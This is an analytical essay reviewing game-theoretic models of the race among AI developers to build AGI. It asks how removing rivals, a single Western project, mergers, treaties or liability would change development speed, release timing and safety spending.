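In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting them into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. The model assumes that being first is extremely valuable. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

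When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to build AGI even though its expected value to them is negative. Wioletta Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works: a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the same problem with the mathematics of investment under uncertainty and calls it the "suicide region". A lone developer does not face this problem, because it can prevent the catastrophe by not building AGI.

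In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms that expect to gain from AGI spend some of the extra resources on making it work safely. With more firms than that, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A lone developer that took over its rivals' chips would therefore be safer than before, but also faster.

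The firms in this model care only about the expected payoff from AGI. Someone who enjoys the work, or wants to see AGI before he dies, would put more into speed than the model predicts. So the model gives good reason to think that firms would hurry less if there were fewer of them, but we cannot use it to estimate how much a firm run by such a person would still hurry.

An older model makes the last rival look especially important. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works properly equals the level of safety the team chose. The model also varies the teams' *enmity* from 0, where they do not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

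Armstrong and colleagues' formula puts the chance of disaster at 80% with five teams, 67% with three and 50% with two. These figures assume that each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1), that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and that cutting safety completely helps a team as much as the widest possible gap in capability. The paper does not discuss a team on its own, but such a team would win however careful it was, so it should take every precaution. Removing the last rival would then lower the risk by 50 percentage points, compared with 30 for removing the three before it.

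The lone team is so careful partly because the model leaves out time. Precautions can make a team lose the race but never delay its work, so a lone team would have no reason to skimp on them even if it were desperate to see AGI. If precautions took years, a team that cared about people dying in the meantime would face Bostrom's tradeoff again.

### A model with time in it

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period from AI that can automate the engineering work of AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for all three, in their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures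 Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents his results as an illustration.

At the racing companies' pace, one more month of delay would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to about 27%, a relative gain of more than 8%. It would reduce the value of what they are waiting for by only 0.25%, the monthly discount rate that Gan assumes. The companies still don't wait, for two other reasons. Each counts only its own third of the harm, which has the same effect as tripling the loss from a month's delay to 0.75%. The contest for the commercial prize has to account for the rest, over 7%.

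Gan compares the race with a common rule for three companies, but a lone developer would resemble the companies under that rule because it would have nobody to beat and would bear all the harm to its own business. If it also discounted the future at 0.25% a month and faced the same dangers, it should go about as slowly as they do.

Suppose a lone developer also counts the people who die while waiting for AGI, at Bostrom's average of 2.5% a year. A month's delay would then reduce AGI's value to the developer by about 0.46%. For a founder with ten years to live who cares only about his own chance of seeing AGI, the reduction would be about 1.1%. A lone developer would hurry as much as three racing companies only if the reduction were 8.3%, which would make AGI next year worth little more than a third as much to it as AGI now. Few people care that much about a one-year delay, even if they strongly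 believe AGI would bring cures.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that rivals cause most of the speed, because Gan's method partly builds the answer in. He adjusts the strength of the contest until the racing companies choose to put half their compute into research, so the contest accounts for all the haste that discounting and shared harm do not explain. If real developers also hurry out of curiosity or ambition, or to increase their sales, the model includes that haste in the effect of competition. Gan's estimate of the contest's share of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule also varies. It is over 90% if the risk at full speed is 75% and we remove the contest first, but 44% if that risk is 25% and we average over the order in which we remove the two causes.

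The 69 months also seem too long for a real company. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so a developer that wants to go slowly has to keep cutting the share it spends on research. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, a wait of 69 months means lowering that share from half of all compute to less than a thousandth. His companies can do this because income from customers is not part of what they maximise, but a real developer with no rival would still want to sell better models.

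### Why a lone firm might accept more risk

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, include that income in their model. Two firms each choose at every moment how fast to advance. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at its own steady rate. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any time. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink by a smaller amount as its rival's capability grows.

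If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, they go no faster than safety allows, even without an agreement, because the leader can protect its own profits by pausing. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what the firms expect of each other. This is a more hopeful view of competition than Gan's, since rivals can sometimes restrain themselves.

Fudenberg and Koh do not consider a firm on its own, but their profit formula still applies without a rival. Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a firm's profits by 8%, a rival's year of development lowers them by 6%, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. When two equal firms race, each gains only 2% a year, because the other's progress cancels most of the gain from its own. Racing instead of keeping pace with safety adds half of that, or 1% a year, so both would be better off holding back whenever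 the chance of disaster above the threshold is more than 1% a year.

A lone firm would keep the whole 8%. Racing would add 4% a year to its profits, so it would hold back only if the yearly chance of disaster were above 4%. If that chance were 2%, a lone firm would race, whereas two rivals would both gain from holding back, though they might fail to do so.

Removing a rival takes away the fear of losing but can also make each advance more profitable. Which effect is larger depends on how much of a new model's income is taken from competitors. If most of OpenAI's new customers would otherwise have paid Anthropic, a lone developer would have less reason to hurry than either company does now, but it could have more reason if most of them were new to AI.

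### Three situations and three measures of speed

The directions in the table below are judgements based on these models and on how Google, OpenAI, NASA and Los Alamos behaved. The confidence levels apply only to the direction, because there is no evidence for estimating the size of the change.

| Situation | How fast capabilities grow | How soon a finished model comes out | Share of resources for safety |
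|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign rivals removed | Slightly slower (low confidence) | About the same (medium) | Slightly larger (low) |
| Present rivals removed | Slower, perhaps after an early spurt (low) | Later (medium) | Larger (medium) |
| All rivals excluded | Slower, but still moving (medium) | Much later (medium) | Larger (medium) |

The direct effect of removing foreign rivals depends on how much the remaining companies dislike losing to each other. Suppose two of the five teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model are foreign and disappear. If the other three are still as hostile to each other as before, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 67%. It falls to 33% if each minds a domestic rival's success only half as much as a disaster, and to zero if each minds it a third as much or less.

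At Davos, Amodei in effect claimed that there is little enmity between him and Hassabis, which is believable. The same claim would be harder to believe about Amodei and Altman, whose companies have argued over who deserves credit for a theorem.

The indirect effect could be much larger. Without China to beat, the US government would lose its main argument against limiting the pace at home. If it then imposed a limit, or allowed the companies to agree on one, development could slow a lot. Confidence in that cell is low because the result depends on a political decision that nobody has had to make.

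If every current rival disappeared but new ones could enter, the remaining developer might speed up for a while, using its spare compute and existing chip contracts. It would then gain less from each extra month of lead, though it would still have to stay ahead of newcomers.

A permanently protected developer would also stop fearing newcomers. It would probably not stop work, because it would still have customers, researchers who enjoy the problem and perhaps an owner who wants to live longer. An owner who thinks safety research has stalled could keep the current pace, since waiting would bring no benefit under Bostrom's rule.

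The middle column deserves more confidence than the first, because competition affected release more than development at both Google and OpenAI. However, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can make firms deploy AI too early, to be first, or too late, because each waits to learn from the others' mistakes. A lone developer would have no rivals to learn from, so it might release a limited version early to find out what goes wrong, which is close to what Altman recommended in 2023.

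Every model that includes safety spending predicts that safety would take a larger share of spending with fewer rivals. None of them includes Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which rivals push each other on safety. A lone developer would lose that reason to be careful, so the last column does not list the direction as certain.

### One Western project

Some proposals would deliberately remove rivals. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* quotes a 2024 prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the American government would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd that a government would let a startup develop superintelligence. Such a project would end the race among American companies but not the race with foreign rivals, the opposite of the situation Amodei described at Davos.

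Rose Hadshar, Tom Davidson and colleagues accept in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single project would reduce racing between Western developers, but they are unsure how it would affect the race with China. Combining the companies' chips and staff could give the West a longer lead, which it might use to go slowly, or it might simply go faster. China might also respond to a national project by speeding up its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that racing in general makes opponents more likely to race.

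The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would leave fewer places to guard but would be a more valuable target for spies. Hadshar, Davidson and colleagues worry most about concentrated power. With several projects, no group has much better AI than everyone else, and each can check the others. A single project closely tied to the government would remove that check, which is the main reason they tentatively oppose one.

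Under their analysis, much still depends on the motives of whoever runs the project. A longer lead makes AGI safer only if somebody is willing to use the extra time. If the project's leaders still wanted speed, because they expected AGI to cure diseases or wanted credit for building it, the project would need a rule, written in advance, about how many months of its lead it must use for testing. It would also need people with no stake in the launch who could refuse to approve it. Ordinary political oversight might not be enough. Byrnes' fear of a congressional investigation was one of the reasons to finish the atomic bomb, and a government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AGI would want something to show for it.

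An international project could remove every rival if its members also stopped anyone else from building AGI. Its members would not all want the same pace, since by Bostrom's reasoning countries with older or sicker populations should want to launch sooner. They would therefore need to agree on a voting rule for the launch before anyone knew how well the system worked. If a simple majority could decide, countries that wanted to wait might have given up their own programmes only to help others launch.

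### Mergers and a cautious competitor

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which they consider the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. Dziuda also favours fewer competitors and supporting those that remain "so that they have room to pursue both safety and new capability."

That combination relies on the remaining firms wanting safety once they can afford it. If a merged developer wanted speed for its own sake, it would mostly use the support to go faster. A government could require it to spend a fixed share of its resources on safety, but this might achieve little if the pace stayed the same. In Gan's model, making every racing company spend a quarter of its compute on safety, five times the usual share, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. A merger would therefore need a limit on pace as well as a safety budget. It would also need a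 way to deal with staff who leave to start a new company.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider adding a developer instead of removing one. A public project that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private companies to be more cautious. A company that races because it fears a reckless winner might then have less reason to hurry. But the project would do little to slow someone who wants to be the person who builds AGI, because they would still lose if the public project got there first.

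Gan describes another way to remove the competition while keeping the companies. If every company published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. He notes that real releases come late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can read them too. The slowdown also depends on the companies having no other reason to hurry. If they were curious, or wanted cures quickly, each could build on everyone else's discoveries, and AGI would arrive sooner.

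### A treaty or a common rule

An agreement to slow down stops rivals from racing without removing them. If one company alone adopts the slower pace in Gan's model, the others slow down only partway. The White House accord that six companies signed in September would not slow the race in his model, because it provides for audits but sets no limit on speed.

In a stag hunt, each side keeps to an agreement willingly if it trusts the other enough. The payoffs in the philosophy teacher's post show how much trust that takes. With *W* at 1 and *D* at 9, a developer that puts the risk at 20% should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If it puts the risk at 11%, it needs to be about 90% sure, and at 50%, only 11% sure. Evidence that AI is dangerous therefore makes an agreement easier to keep, because each side needs less trust in the other.

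Inspectors could supply some of that reassurance, and Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that they should look at unreleased models as well as products. If firms can hide their internal capabilities for a while, each can build a bigger lead before the other reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that teams take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. In their model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so a team that learns it is nearly tied with a rival can respond only by cutting corners. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other over time, which seems closer to a treaty with regular inspections.

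In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz suggests first waiving antitrust law so that AI companies can talk, test each other's models and make safety agreements. He would then open the same channels to China and start building ways to monitor an agreement. This would help companies that want to slow down but are afraid to do it alone.

Trust would not be enough to slow developers that want speed anyway. If their *N* is high enough, both sides prefer building to stopping, so neither has a reason to sign a treaty. Somebody else would have to impose the limit and punish breaches severely enough to outweigh what the developer expected to gain by going ahead.

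Legal liability is one punishment that would apply equally to a developer with no rivals. Nobody could sue after an extinction, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the same alignment failure could cause a disaster with or without survivors, and that a developer cannot tell beforehand which it would be. The fear of paying for the smaller disaster would then discourage it from risking the larger one. This deterrent would work best on a developer that wants wealth. One that expected to control the most powerful technology in the world might not worry much about being sued.
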